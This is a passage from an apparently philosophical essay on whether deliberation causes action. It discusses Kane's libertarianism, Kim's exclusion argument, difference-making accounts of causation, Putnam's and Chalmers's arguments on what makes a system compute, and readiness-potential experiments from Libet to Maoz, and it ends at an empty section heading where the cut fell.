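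A defender of requiredism might reply that the program was in control only on the trips where the random event didn't occur. But on those trips, too, it was undetermined whether the mechanism would work. The libertarian philosopher Robert Kane gives an example with the same structure in *Free Will: New Perspectives on an Ancient Problem*, where an assassin's arm may twitch because of an undetermined event in his nerves. If he hits the prime minister anyway, he has done what he was trying to do, and the fact that he might have missed doesn't excuse him.

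### Whether chance can add to control

Chance is only an obstacle in the assassin's case, but Kane thinks it contributes to freedom in some other choices. He describes a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting who sees an assault in an alley. She is torn between stopping to call for help, out of conscience, and keeping going, out of ambition. Kane supposes that a separate network of neurons in her brain works towards each choice, and that each network creates undetermined noise that obstructs the other. Whichever she chooses, she will have succeeded in something she was trying to do, for reasons of her own. Kane calls this "plural voluntary control", meaning that she can choose either way on purpose. In a deterministic world, an agent in her exact situation could exercise control in only one way.

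Critics reply that the indeterminism adds only luck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incompatibilist (Nondeterministic) Theories of Free Will* illustrates the luck objection with a man who decides to steal. If his decision was undetermined until he made it, then in some possible world exactly like ours up to that moment, he decides not to steal. Nothing about him beforehand accounts for the difference, so it is a matter of luck, and he can't be responsible for it. Kane takes this objection seriously and gives his own example. Jane thinks hard about where to vacation and comes to prefer Hawaii to Colorado. If exactly the same thinking could have ended in her choosing Colorado, she might well wonder what had gone wrong and consult a neurologist.

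Kane therefore wants chance only where the agent is torn, and the transport program can come close to this. At exactly 1.00 a minute, the bus and the taxi both come to 22, so something other than the scores has to break the tie. The traveller loses nothing if a random event breaks it, because the evaluation supports both journeys equally, but she has no advantage over a program that picks whichever tied option is listed first. The businesswoman's problem is harder, because conscience and ambition may have no common scale. Kane is right that an undetermined choice of either could still be hers and made for a reason. But because she doesn't control the noise, it is much less clear that she has more control than she would if some settled fact about her brain had determined the choice.

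Kane's defence also relies on effort. He compares the businesswoman to a husband who smashes a glass table in a rage and is responsible for breaking it, although it might not have broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the husband is responsible because his effort to break it was free. The businesswoman's two efforts would have to be free as well, and their freedom needs its own explanation. A second objection in the entry is that trying to make two incompatible choices at once may not be rational. Kane replies that the brain processes many things in parallel.

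Other libertarians have better replies to the charge of luck. Christopher Franklin argues that a desire for money can explain the theft by raising its probability and helping to cause it. A desire to act rightly would have explained the other decision in the same way. Alfred Mele, who has worked out several libertarian accounts, points out that people's past actions shape the probabilities of their later ones. He adds that a small boy who decides not to snatch his sister's toy deserves some credit, even if there was a chance he would snatch it. These replies make it plausible that an undetermined decision can be more than luck, but they don't show that indeterminism improves the agent's control.

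Mele has also suggested putting the chance earlier, so that it affects which beliefs come to mind during deliberation. Suppose it is undetermined whether the traveller, deciding without her phone, remembers that there is a bus. At 0.20 a minute she will take the bus if she remembers it and walk if she doesn't, and in both cases her action follows reliably from her comparison. This keeps the future open while taking away little of her control. But it is open only because she might or might not remember the bus, and she has no control over that. Once she has remembered it or failed to, events that were not up to her may determine her decision, and incompatibilists usually say that this kind of thing rules out freedom.

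In *Naturalising Agent Causation*, Potter and the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell (2022) give chance a different role. They propose eight criteria that together would make a whole organism, and not just its parts, a cause of what happens. One criterion is indeterminacy at the lowest physical level. The idea is that if the particles do not determine everything, the way the organism is organised can determine some of the rest. *Efficient, Formal, Material, and Final Causes in Biology and Technology* cites related work on how randomness among molecules provides a range of outcomes for higher levels to select from. Such variety can be useful, but control comes from the selecting, and a deterministic source of variety might work equally well. Computer programs that need random numbers, for example, usually get them from deterministic formulas.

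Some libertarians say instead that the agent, as a lasting thing, causes the decision directly and not through events such as having a desire. *The libertarian predicament* argues that the main theories of this kind only add the agent's causing to an ordinary intentional action, and so can't explain why indeterminism is needed. Kane's definition of free will, as the power to be the ultimate creator of some of one's own purposes, suggests a better argument for requiring indeterminism. A person might want that power even if it gave her no more control over which bus she caught.

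### Thermostats and chess programs

Another objection is that if a deterministic procedure is enough for choosing, far too many things choose. A thermostat that turns the heating on or off depending on the temperature would count as choosing, and so would a chess program that picks moves. Weissman, in a chapter on free will, describes how people feel diminished by the idea that human self-control is only a version of the control found in sophisticated machines.

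McCarthy's theory excludes an ordinary thermostat because it follows a situation-action rule and doesn't compare options. It excludes the blink reflex for the same reason, although deciding whether to push through bushes that might scratch one's eyes would count. It includes chess programs, which compare the consequences of different moves, but not every program that plays well. Two programs for noughts and crosses could make identical moves, one by comparing the options and the other by looking up each position in a table. Because their internal structures differ, only the first would have free will in his sense.

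This makes it hard to tell from outside whether an animal qualifies, so McCarthy proposes an experiment with apes. The ape moves a lever that knocks a prize off a shelf to the left or the right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, and ends up with either this ape or a rival. If an ape practised on half of the 64 possible arrangements and then got the prize on its first attempt at each of the rest, McCarthy would take this as good evidence that it was predicting where the prize would go, whereas with a single baffle it might only have learned a rule.

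Julius separates choices from spasms by saying that a choice is a "closed-loop" process, in which feedback checks whether an action serves the agent's goals. But feedback doesn't separate people from thermostats, because a thermostat is a standard example of a feedback system. Unlike a person, a thermostat doesn't predict what would happen if the heating stayed off. A more elaborate heating controller could predict the temperature and the fuel bill for several settings and pick the best, which would make it a choice machine.

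Some accounts set stricter conditions for agency. *A Stochastic Process Model for Free Agency under Indeterminism* (2018) agrees that thermostats make a causal difference without acting freely, and it also requires free agency to be non-rigid, flexible and adaptive, and sensible. Those conditions exclude the thermostat but perhaps not a program that improves at chess by studying the games it has lost. Julius adds the ability to revise one's own preferences. Wanting a healthier diet, Julius decided to like broccoli, ate it often and insisted it was delicious, and within a couple of years no longer had to pretend. A chess program that gets better at winning has not considered whether it wants to win. Potter and Mitchell's criteria include that an organism keeps itself going, that its history influences it, and that norms apply to it as a whole. Failing to find food is bad for a starving animal,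 but it is hard to find a similar sense in which losing a game is bad for the program.

A deterministic system could have all of these features except Potter and Mitchell's low-level indeterminacy. A person and a thermostat could therefore be equally deterministic and still differ greatly as agents. Where to draw the line between agents and other systems depends partly on what the word "agent" is for. *A Chance for Attributable Agency* (2015) observes that people already use it generously, in everyday remarks about cats that push books off tables and phones that tell their owners to turn left. McCarthy accepts that chess programs have free will in his thin sense, but says that praise and blame require more structure than his theory contains. The objection is therefore serious for anyone who thinks comparing options is enough for moral responsibility. It does not count against the claim that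 comparing options makes a difference, since a chess program that skipped its comparisons would play worse moves, whether or not it counts as an agent.

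## Whether the deliberation or the underlying physics causes the action

When the traveller's phone picks the bus, one can explain the result by the comparison of journeys or by the voltages in the chip. Each voltage follows from earlier ones, and together they are enough to put the word "bus" on the screen, which seems to leave nothing for the comparison to do. From the late 1980s the philosopher Jaegwon Kim pressed a worry of this kind about minds and brains. Philosophers call it the exclusion argument, and for deliberation it goes like this:

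1. Every action has a sufficient physical cause, meaning a physical condition that is enough to bring it about.
2. An action with a sufficient physical cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide.
3. Deliberation is distinct from the physical processes that underlie it.
4. So deliberation does not cause actions.

The exception in premise 2 allows for cases such as a firing squad, where several bullets hit the prisoner at once and any one of them would have killed him. Unlike the bullets, deliberation and brain activity are not independent of each other. Even philosophers who accept premise 3 usually hold that deliberation "supervenes" on physical processes, meaning that a person's deliberation could not differ without some physical difference.

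Kim did not accept the conclusion. *What's Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?* (Morris, 2022) explains that he thought it clear that there are mental causes, so he rejected premise 3 and held that mental causes are physical causes under another description. By contrast, Norman Malcolm used the argument's reasoning in 1968 to conclude that reasons could not be causes of actions at all, according to *Kim on Causation and Mental Causation* (Raatikainen, 2018).

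List and Menzies (2017), in *My brain made me do it*, turn this argument into one against free will by adding the premise that an action is free only if the agent's mental states cause it. They think many neuroscientists who call free will an illusion implicitly rely on a similar argument. One of their examples is Sam Harris, who holds that people only witness their decisions. The argument does not need determinism, since premise 1 can be true of every event that has a cause even if some events have none.

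The failure of the idle argument does not show that deliberation causes action. The doctor came only when the sick man decided to call her, but a decision could reliably precede a call without causing it. A falling barometer reliably precedes a storm but does not cause it, because a drop in air pressure causes both. If the man's decision were likewise a by-product of the brain activity that moved his hand to the phone, then the central argument's second premise, that deliberation produces the action, would be false.

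### The identity reply

The simplest reply is to agree with Kim that premise 3 is false. In the 1950s Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart proposed that mental states are brain states. David Armstrong and David Lewis later supported this by arguing, in Raatikainen's summary, that we pick out mental states by their causal roles, and physical states turn out to play those roles, so the mental states are those physical states. If a craving for something sweet is whatever makes a person reach for the biscuits, and a certain brain state makes her reach for them, the craving is that brain state. Yudkowsky makes the same reply in everyday terms with his comparison to a hand and its fingers.

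One objection to the identity theory is that the same computation can run on different physical states. Suppose someone builds a machine out of brass gears that carries out the transport program's four steps. It picks the bus when set to 0.20 a minute, just as the phone does. If comparing journeys is a kind of electrical activity in silicon, the gears cannot be comparing journeys, even though they list, predict, score and pick in the same order. Hilary Putnam made this objection about minds in 1967, and it is the main reason the identity theory lost support.

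A weaker identity claim can answer this objection. Perhaps the shopper's weighing of sugar against price this afternoon was identical to particular electrical activity in her brain, even though comparisons in general are not identical to any one kind of physical process. That activity would then not be a separate cause of her choice.

This blocks the argument as stated, but a version of the worry survives. Suppose someone broke a window with a paperweight that was a birthday present. Then a birthday present broke the window, but its being a present had nothing to do with the breaking. Defenders of deliberation want to say that the shopper's weighing caused her choice because it was a weighing of sugar against price, and identity alone does not guarantee that.

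List and Menzies also object to identifying intentions with brain states on the grounds that people can rationally control their intentions but not their brain states, partly because they are seldom aware of their brain states. This objection is less convincing. Someone who switches on a lamp controls an electrical circuit even if she has never heard of circuits, and if intentions were brain states, people would likewise control their brain states without knowing it.

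### The difference-making reply

List and Menzies prefer to reject premise 2. They rely on an account of causation as difference-making, on which C causes E if two conditions hold:

- If C were to occur, E would occur.
- If C were not to occur, E would not occur.

Suppose the traveller owns both the phone and the gear machine, and used the phone today. The two machines can share a program state in which the bus has the lowest total. If the bus had the lowest total, the program would pick it on either machine. If it did not, for example because roadworks had slowed the bus, the program would pick something else, so the program state passes both tests.

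The exact physical state of the phone, down to the last electron, meets the first condition, because the phone picks the bus whenever it is in that state. It fails the second condition because it includes many details that did not affect the outcome. If the phone had not been in that exact state, the traveller would probably still have taken the bus. She might have used the gears, or the phone might have stored the same numbers in another part of its memory.

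A description can be too specific without mentioning physics at all. Leaving aside ties, the program picks the bus at any value between 0.10 and 1.00 a minute:

| Possible cause of picking the bus | If it were so, would the program pick the bus? | If it were not so, would the program pick something else? |
|---|---|---|
| **The value is between 0.10 and 1.00** | Yes | Yes |
| **The value is exactly 0.20** | Yes | No, since 0.30 also gives the bus |
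| **The value is no more than 1.00** | No, since 0.05 gives walking | Yes |
| **The phone is in its exact physical state** | Yes | No, since other states also give the bus |

So a physical state can be sufficient for an action while something at a higher level makes the difference to whether the action happens. If causes are difference-makers, premise 2 is false.

Raatikainen argues that the exclusion argument owes much of its appeal to the phrase "sufficient cause", which conflates being sufficient for an effect with causing it. A man who takes birth control pills has done something sufficient for not becoming pregnant, but the pills are not why he isn't pregnant. If 10,000 people each receive a 10-millisievert dose of radiation, about five of them will probably develop cancer because of it, although the dose is far from sufficient for cancer. Raatikainen also cites philosophers who reject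 premise 2 because a short circuit and the oxygen in the room can both cause the same fire. That example is weaker, because neither is sufficient without the other, and Kim's premise is about what remains to be done once a sufficient cause is in place.

The philosopher James Woodward developed interventionism, now the most influential version of this approach. Roughly, it holds that C causes E if intervening on C from outside would change E. Woodward applied it to the exclusion argument in *Mental Causation and Neural Mechanisms* (2008). *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* (2011) argues that the exclusion argument depends on mistakes about what to hold fixed when testing for a cause. To test whether the barometer causes storms, someone can keep the air pressure the same, push the needle down with a finger, and find that no storm arrives. No one can keep every electron in the phone in place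 while changing which journey has the lowest total, because the totals supervene on the electrons. The impossibility of this test is not evidence that the totals do nothing. Testing them requires changing them in a way that can be done, such as by entering a new fare, and that can change the choice.

Richard Andersen's group at Caltech recorded from individual neurons in a region of monkeys' brains that encodes plans to reach for things. A program used the neurons' firing rates to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, with 67.5 percent accuracy, compared with about 12.5 percent for guessing. Woodward introduced this experiment into the debate, and List and Menzies discuss it in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*. Many different sequences of firing produce the same rate, so the monkey could have had the same intention with its neurons firing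 in a different order. List and Menzies conclude that the intention, rather than the particular sequence, caused the reach.

They say that in such cases the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one, which they call "downwards exclusion". This happens when the effect would have followed even if the cause had taken a slightly different physical form. Where the exact form does matter, they say, the higher-level state and its physical form can both be difference-makers. The intention is a cause in both cases.

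The monkey example does not show that mind and brain are competing causes, however. The average firing rate is also a fact about neurons, and it seems about as good a difference-maker as the intention. A physicist could likewise group together all the states of the phone in which the bus has the lowest total, and that large group would pass both tests. The exact microscopic state still fails, but that does not show that nothing physical makes the difference. Shapiro, in *Mental Manipulations and the Problem of Causal Exclusion*, thinks that interventionism is the right answer to Kim, but that Woodward, List and Menzies go wrong by bringing in multiple realisation. Woodward's *Intervening in the Exclusion Argument* (2014) defends a treatment that differs in some respects from that of List and Menzies. The central argument requires deliberation to make a difference, but not to be the only thing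 that does.

Difference-making can also favor explanations that are too high-level. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, argues that Woodward's account may end up recommending explanations so high-level that they are nearly empty. For example, "the phone was in some state that leads to picking the bus" passes both tests but explains nothing. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, accepts that difference-making is enough for mental causation but finds that it also lets in other higher-level causes that may look problematic. Stern and Eva (2020), in *Antireductionist Interventionism*, report that Alexander Gebharter has argued that the formal theory behind replies based on difference-making supports Kim. So passing both tests is not enough for a good causal explanation. Explaining the choice by the phone's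 comparison of journeys is not empty in this way, though, because it identifies which facts would have to change for the phone to choose differently.

That is how people influence one another in practice. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, uses the term "control variable" for something that one can change in order to bring about systematic changes in something else. A shop that wants the shopper to buy the other cereal cuts its price or prints a health claim on the box. It would get nowhere by trying to rearrange her neurons one at a time. List proposes the same test for AI systems, asking whether their goals and representations ever explain what they do better than the underlying algorithm does. (He thinks free will also requires alternative possibilities, for which he has a separate theory.)

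### Causing as producing

Kim replied that one thing can depend on another without being produced by it. If a neighbour forgets to water the plants, they die, and they would have lived if she had watered them, but the process that kills them happens inside the plants while she is away. In a passage from 2007 that Raatikainen quotes, Kim wrote that "agency requires the productive/generative conception of causation". By production he meant a real physical connection between cause and effect, such as a flow of energy or the transfer of momentum when one billiard ball strikes another.

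On this view, the physics looks like the better candidate for the cause of the action. List and Menzies accept that the cause that produces an effect can differ from the cause that makes the difference to whether it happens. When boiling water bursts a flask, the producing cause may be the motion of the molecules that struck the glass, while the boiling made the difference, because other molecules would have broken the flask if those had not. Kim could likewise say that the shopper's weighing of the sugar may help us predict when she will choose the healthier box, but that the ions and proteins moved her arm.

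Kim is right that the two conditions describe a pattern of dependence and not a mechanism, but the claim that agency needs more than that is harder to defend. Raatikainen shows that Kim's view of causation was not consistent. In 1993 he relied on laws and sufficient conditions, and at various times, including in 2014, he said that the exclusion argument works on any of the main theories. The theory he favoured in 2007 defines causation by the transfer of conserved quantities such as energy, but it doesn't separate the transfers that matter to an effect from those that don't. A cue that strikes a billiard ball gives it momentum and also a dot of blue chalk. Both are transfers of a conserved quantity, but only the momentum affects where the ball goes. The obvious way to tell them apart is to ask what would have happened without the chalk, which is a question about difference-making.

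Production may not fit human movement very well either. Russo (2016), in *Kim's dilemma*, argues that mental causation is not productive because it works by double prevention, in which one event removes something that was preventing another. For example, pulling out a bath plug removes an obstacle, and gravity moves the water. Similarly, a nerve signal starts a reaction that unblocks the places where a muscle's filaments can grip each other, and energy already stored in the muscle supplies the force that lifts the arm. If agency required the cause to pass energy to the effect, that would rule out nerve signals along with intentions, even though everyone agrees that a person's nerves play a part in her picking up a box.

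Someone who believes that only the most basic physical events cause anything has no special reason to worry about deliberation, because the same view applies to storms and viruses. On this view, saying that a storm flattened a house or that a virus made someone ill is only a loose way of talking about particles.

The two replies also work better together. If the shopper's weighing consisted of a particular physical process, then it produced her movement in whatever sense that process did. Difference-making adds a reason, missing in the paperweight's case, to think that the episode had its effect because it was a weighing of sugar against price. If she had given the price more weight, she would have taken the other box. That is a claim about how people work, and List and Menzies rightly treat it as a question for experiments. The best-known evidence against it is the readiness potential, brain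 activity that precedes some conscious decisions to move.

### What makes it true that a brain computes

Both replies assume there is a fact about which computation a physical system performs. In a 1988 book, Putnam claimed to prove that every ordinary physical system carries out every computation of a certain simple kind. Chalmers (1996) sets out the proof in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Between 12:00 and 12:07, outside influences such as radiation ensure that a rock's total physical state is never exactly the same twice. A simple machine switches back and forth between two states, A and B. If we divide the rock's seven minutes into seven stages and label the first, third, fifth and seventh "A" and the others "B", the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA, just as the machine would. John Searle similarly claimed that, under the right interpretation, his wall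 was running the word processor WordStar.

In the same way, someone could label four successive minutes of the rock "list", "predict", "score" and "pick the bus". If such labelling were enough for computation, a rock could compute a decision just as a brain does. The computation would then exist only in the labels, which could not have caused the traveller to board a bus because they were applied afterwards.

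Chalmers replies that the labels match only a single run. To carry out a computation, a system must have a causal structure that mirrors the whole program, including the steps not used in that run. If the taxi fare fell from 12 to 1, the phone would give the taxi a total of 3 and pick it. Nothing in the rock corresponds to the fare, and no change to the rock would make "pick the taxi" the right label for its next stage. Even the stages that did occur were unreliable, since a slightly different breeze could have sent the rock into a state with no label.

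Chalmers admits that this requirement is not strict enough. A rock with a reliable clock and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it would satisfy the requirement for every machine that takes no input. He infers that such machines are too simple to describe a mind. Adding inputs helps but leaves an odd case. One program might display 0 whatever number it receives, while another checks whether the number is prime and then displays 0 anyway. A device that runs the first program would also count as running the second if it had a dial and kept a record of its inputs.

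Chalmers therefore requires the computation's states to have parts. Each part must correspond to a separate region of the physical system and change in response to the others as the program specifies. In the phone, these parts would be the minutes, the fares and the totals. A fake could meet this condition only if every part recorded every other part at each step. With three parts, the system would triple in size at each step and reach about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original size after 100 steps, which is impossible for a rock or a wall.

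Chalmers thinks that even an impossibly large fake should not count, but he has no exact rule to exclude it. His condition may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory store the same item in different places at different times. And a system can carry out several computations at once, so an observer has some choice about which one to describe. But her choice doesn't determine whether the system carries out that computation, and that is enough to answer Searle.

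Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker claim than Putnam's, that over a limited time every open system carries out the trace of a program's run, the sequence of states the program actually goes through. Chalmers can accept this because he thinks a trace is not enough for thinking. He says a videotape of his life could go through the same sequence of states as he did, but it would not be a thinking thing. He leaves open the difficult question of whether what a system would have done in other circumstances could matter to its conscious experience. It plainly matters to deliberation, since someone who would have bought the same cereal whatever the labels said was not choosing on the basis of the labels.

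Chalmers remarks that even if a human life follows a single path, describing that path does not fully describe the person, who would have functioned differently if things in the world had gone slightly differently. A deterministic brain and a recording of it might go through matching sequences, but only the brain would have responded to a change in the price.

### How much depends on the word "computation"

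The central argument does not need the word "computation". The standard theory of action, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* presents it, explains intentional action by causation through the agent's mental states and events, and that does not require the states to be steps in a program. The argument needs only a causal process that responds to reasons, in the sense that it would have led to a different action if the person had seen good enough reason for one. Putting the argument this way avoids Putnam's challenge, because responding to reasons already involves the dependence on changed circumstances that the rock lacks, but it does not avoid Kim's, since one can ask of any such process whether the underlying physics alone causes the action.

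The comparison with computers is still a useful illustration, but Chalmers allows that the causal organisation behind a mind might be continuous, or even impossible for any program to reproduce exactly. Even if neuroscientists found this to be true of the brain, the shopper would still put the box back when she learned that it contained nuts and that she was allergic to them.

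## What brain research shows about deliberation causing action

The central argument's second premise, that deliberation produces the action, is a claim about how brains work, and experiments could show it to be false. They might show that people act the same way however their deliberation turns out, or that the brain settles on an action before deliberation begins. In the second case, deliberation would come too late to cause the choice. Evidence about timing can therefore refute the premise, but it can't establish it, because one event can precede another without causing it, as a barometer's fall precedes a storm.

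The central argument needs only the claim that the brain's whole decision process, conscious or not, causes the action. Many people care more about a stronger claim, that the part of the process they are aware of causes it. An experiment showing that all weighing is unconscious would refute the stronger claim without affecting the central argument.

### Libet's clock

In 1965 Kornhuber and Deecke discovered that when people choose when to move, the electrical potential at the top of the head starts to drift a second or more before the movement. This drift is called the readiness potential. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether the conscious intention to move appears just as early.

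Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, reported results from five students. Each watched a spot of light circle a small screen every 2.56 seconds. She waited for one full turn, then flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt the urge, without planning when to move. Afterwards she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes recorded her brain activity and the moment her forearm muscle became active. The team could not get a usable readiness potential from a single movement, so they averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

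When the students had planned none of the movements, the readiness potential began about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. They reported wanting to move only about 200 milliseconds before it did, a gap of about 350 milliseconds. To check the reports, the team also had the students time faint pulses to the skin. The students placed the pulses about 50 milliseconds too early on average, and correcting for that error widens the gap. They also reported that they were already moving about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Errors of this size are a reason not to trust the exact figures, but they are too small to close the gap.

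Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously. Others, including Sam Harris, have gone further and called the experience of consciously deciding an illusion. Libet himself did not reject free will. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* points out that he thought awareness arrived in time to veto the movement.

Even the stronger conclusion would not refute the central argument, because the readiness potential is brain activity, and Libet took it to be part of what initiates the movement. The task also gave the students almost nothing to deliberate about. Cheron and Cebolla (2026) argue in *The performance of mind* that the students had already consciously decided to move, and that only their awareness of the exact timing lagged. This is a fair description of the task, because if the students weighed any reasons for flexing their wrists, they probably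 did so when they agreed to take part. But their agreement doesn't explain why they moved when they did rather than two seconds later.

### A threshold and some noise

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed that random fluctuations largely determine the moment. In their model, activity in the brain's movement system wanders up and down, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold. In each small time step Δ*t*, the level of activity *x* changes by

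Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *cξ*√Δ*t*

*I* is a constant push towards moving, which comes from knowing that the task eventually requires a movement. The leak *k* pulls the level down, more strongly the higher it gets. The last term is noise, where *ξ* is a new random number at each step and *c* sets the size of the noise. In the fitted model, *I* is 0.11, *k* is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.298. Without noise, the level would level off at 0.11 ÷ 0.5, or 0.22, which is below the threshold, so the person would never move. A run of upward fluctuations has to raise it to the threshold.

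The readiness potential can also be explained as a result of averaging random fluctuations in brain activity. Suppose a river's level wanders at random, and someone averages the levels in the hours before each of its last 40 floods. The average will rise, because floods happen when the level is high and the level can't jump there at once. That doesn't mean something triggered the floods when the average began to rise. Similarly, if movements tend to start when fluctuating brain activity is high, averaging 40 recordings aligned to the moment of movement will show a rise, even if nothing in the brain marked its beginning.

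Schurger and colleagues fitted the model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, the model closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential averaged over 14 people. The team then repeated Libet's task with clicks at random times, and people had to press the button as soon as they heard one. If brain activity is always fluctuating, some clicks should come when it is near the threshold, and people should respond to those fastest. The recordings before the fastest third of responses did show a drift like the readiness potential, beginning well before the click. Since nobody could predict the click, this drift could not have been preparation for responding to it.

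On this account, the brain commits to moving now only when its fluctuating activity crosses the threshold, at roughly the time people report the urge. The 350 milliseconds in Libet's experiment therefore don't separate an unconscious decision from later awareness of it. The account doesn't show that the conscious urge causes the movement, which Schurger and colleagues explicitly leave open. It also doesn't require indeterminism, since a deterministic brain could produce such fluctuations.

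Noise may not fully explain the readiness potential. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) had 36 people press a button at their own pace and varied how predictable the sensory result was. They concluded that the potential reflects a prediction of the action's result. A randomly fluctuating signal could also carry such information, so the two findings are compatible.

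### Choosing between charities

If noise determines when someone flicks a wrist, it might have much less influence on a choice they have reasons to make one way. Maoz and colleagues tested this in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019) with 20 people and analysed the data from 18. The participants first rated 50 real non-profit organisations from 1 to 7 by how much they would like to support each with a $1000 donation. They then saw the organisations in pairs and pressed a left or right key as soon as they had decided.

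In "deliberate" blocks, participants chose which of two organisations should receive $1000. In "arbitrary" blocks, both organisations would receive $500 whichever key participants pressed. The team drew lots to decide which choices to honour, and promised in writing that the donations were real. Half the pairs were easy, with ratings at least four points apart, and half were hard, with ratings one point apart. The team also gave occasional memory tests to check that participants were reading the names even when the choice made no difference.

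| | Average response time | Chose the organisation they had rated higher |
|---|---|---|
| **Deliberate, easy** | 2.13 seconds | 99% |
| **Deliberate, hard** | 2.52 seconds | 83% |
| **Arbitrary, easy** | 0.98 seconds | 54% |
| **Arbitrary, hard** | 1.00 seconds | 49% |

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but the team found none that differed reliably from zero before the deliberate ones. If the potential were a general sign of preparing to move, it should have appeared in both conditions, since both ended in the same key presses. A later signal, related to which hand would move, was the same in both.

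The evidence that the potential was absent before deliberate choices is weaker than the evidence that it was present before arbitrary ones. In the main analysis, the result for deliberate choices was inconclusive according to a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit the presence and the absence of an effect. When the team measured from a baseline closer to the movement, the data were about three times as likely if there was no potential as if there was one. Activity drifted significantly in the expected direction in 14 of the 18 participants before arbitrary choices, but in 5 of the 18 before deliberate ones. The team ran further checks to rule out longer response times and eye movements as explanations. They allow that the potential may be much smaller before deliberate choices, rather than absent, and that is the safer conclusion.

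They also extended Schurger's model. One component of the brain accumulates noise and another accumulates the values of the options, and in each component the two options race to a threshold. The value component determines deliberate choices, and the noise component determines arbitrary ones. For an easy deliberate choice, the push towards the higher-rated organisation was 0.23, against 0.06 for the other, with noise of 0.08. For arbitrary choices, the pushes were nearly equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, with noise of 0.22. The model fitted the choices and response times well, and it predicted a readiness potential for arbitrary choices and only a slight slope for deliberate ones. But the team built the separation into the model by giving the noise component no threshold in deliberate choices, and they don't claim that only their model would work. They call the value component's location "Region X"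 because the experiment did not identify it.

*Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* (Fong, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies that found the opposite, a larger readiness potential before deliberate actions than before arbitrary ones. Differences between the tasks might explain the conflict. In the donation task, for example, the names on the screen prompted each decision, whereas Libet's students had no cue to move.

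The behavioural result is more secure and more useful to the central argument. The screens and keys were the same in both conditions, and the order of the blocks was random. When people were told that their choice would determine who got the money, they picked their favourite in 99 percent of easy pairs, compared with 54 percent in the other condition. Their preferences strongly affected which key they pressed when they had a reason to act on them, and had almost no effect when they didn't. This is hard to explain if the weighing only accompanies or rationalises a choice that something else has made.

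### Interrupting people before they move

In some earlier experiments, researchers interrupted people at random moments and asked whether they were already preparing to move. A readiness potential tended to precede the answer "yes", which seemed to link it to conscious intention. In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) suspected that some of those people had been interrupted too late to stop the movement.

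In one experiment, 24 students were asked to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds, but to hold still if they heard a tone. In 27 percent of the trials interrupted by a tone, the students stopped and said they had been preparing to press. In 40 percent, they stopped and said they had not been preparing, and in 9 percent they stopped but were unsure. In the remaining 24 percent, they pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone, before they could have stopped.

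The team analysed the readiness potential in the 20 students who showed one. Before the tone, it was no larger when students said they had been preparing than when they said they had not, and the data were about 11 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. A readiness potential did precede the failures to stop, and when the team grouped those trials with the "yes" answers, the apparent link to awareness returned. These results make it unlikely that the early part of the potential marks the start of an intention people are aware of.

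Another signal, low-beta power, did better. It measures the strength of brain rhythms between 12 and 20 cycles a second, and it was lower over the brain's movement area when people said they had been preparing. The difference was statistically significant, but its Bayes factor was inconclusive, so the result needs confirmation.

In simulations, the data best matched a model in which brain activity fluctuates as Schurger proposed, and people answer according to whether it rises or falls in the 200 milliseconds after the tone. If that is right, people form their answer partly after the tone, so it doesn't simply report what they were aware of before. The recordings did not show the difference after the tone that the model predicts, though a larger response to the sound may have hidden it. A model in which the answers are unrelated to the readiness potential would also explain why the readiness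 potential did not differ.

### Evidence building up to a choice

Fong and colleagues recorded brain activity from 49 adults to look for signs of weighing options. The participants were collecting balloons for an imaginary party. On some trials a balloon showed two colours and they chose one, and on others it showed a single colour, which they had to take. In both cases they pressed the same key with the same finger as soon as they had decided, and reported the colour only afterwards. This separated deciding on a colour from choosing which hand to move.

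Free choices took 1.10 seconds on average and forced ones 0.86. In both, a signal towards the back of the head rose before the key press. It rose more steeply when people decided faster, and it reached about the same height just before they responded, regardless of how long they took. Psychologists expect this pattern if a decision consists of gathering evidence until there is enough. Rhythms over the movement area showed a broadly similar pattern. A version of the readiness potential measured over the same area showed this pattern less reliably, and seemed more like a late step in releasing the movement.

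This is roughly what one would expect if weighing the options produced the choice. But the same signal climbed when there was only one colour to take, so it doesn't specifically track comparison between options. It may reflect gathering evidence of any kind, including evidence about which colour is on the screen. And because the experiment only recorded brain activity, it can't rule out that the climbing signal is a by-product of whatever caused the choice.

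### Changing the process

To exclude that possibility, experimenters have to change the decision process and see whether the action changes too. Telling people that a choice counts, as in the donation task, changes the process from outside the brain, but it doesn't show which brain activity changes the action. Alcohol also changes brain activity and people's choices, but it affects so much of the brain at once that experimenters can learn little from it about any particular process.

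A better test would strengthen or weaken activity in a circuit thought to represent the value of one option, while leaving the options unchanged. If the circuit helps produce the choice, strengthening its activity should make the person pick that option more often, mostly when the options are close in value. If her choices stayed the same, the activity would not be helping to produce them, however well it had predicted them. The experimenter would also have to check that the intervention had not simply made one hand more likely to move.

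Refuting the central argument would require evidence that no process sensitive to a person's options and reasons contributes to what she does. A negative result for one circuit would not be enough, because another part of the brain might weigh those options and reasons. The charity choices are already strong evidence that some such process does contribute.

### Conscious deliberation

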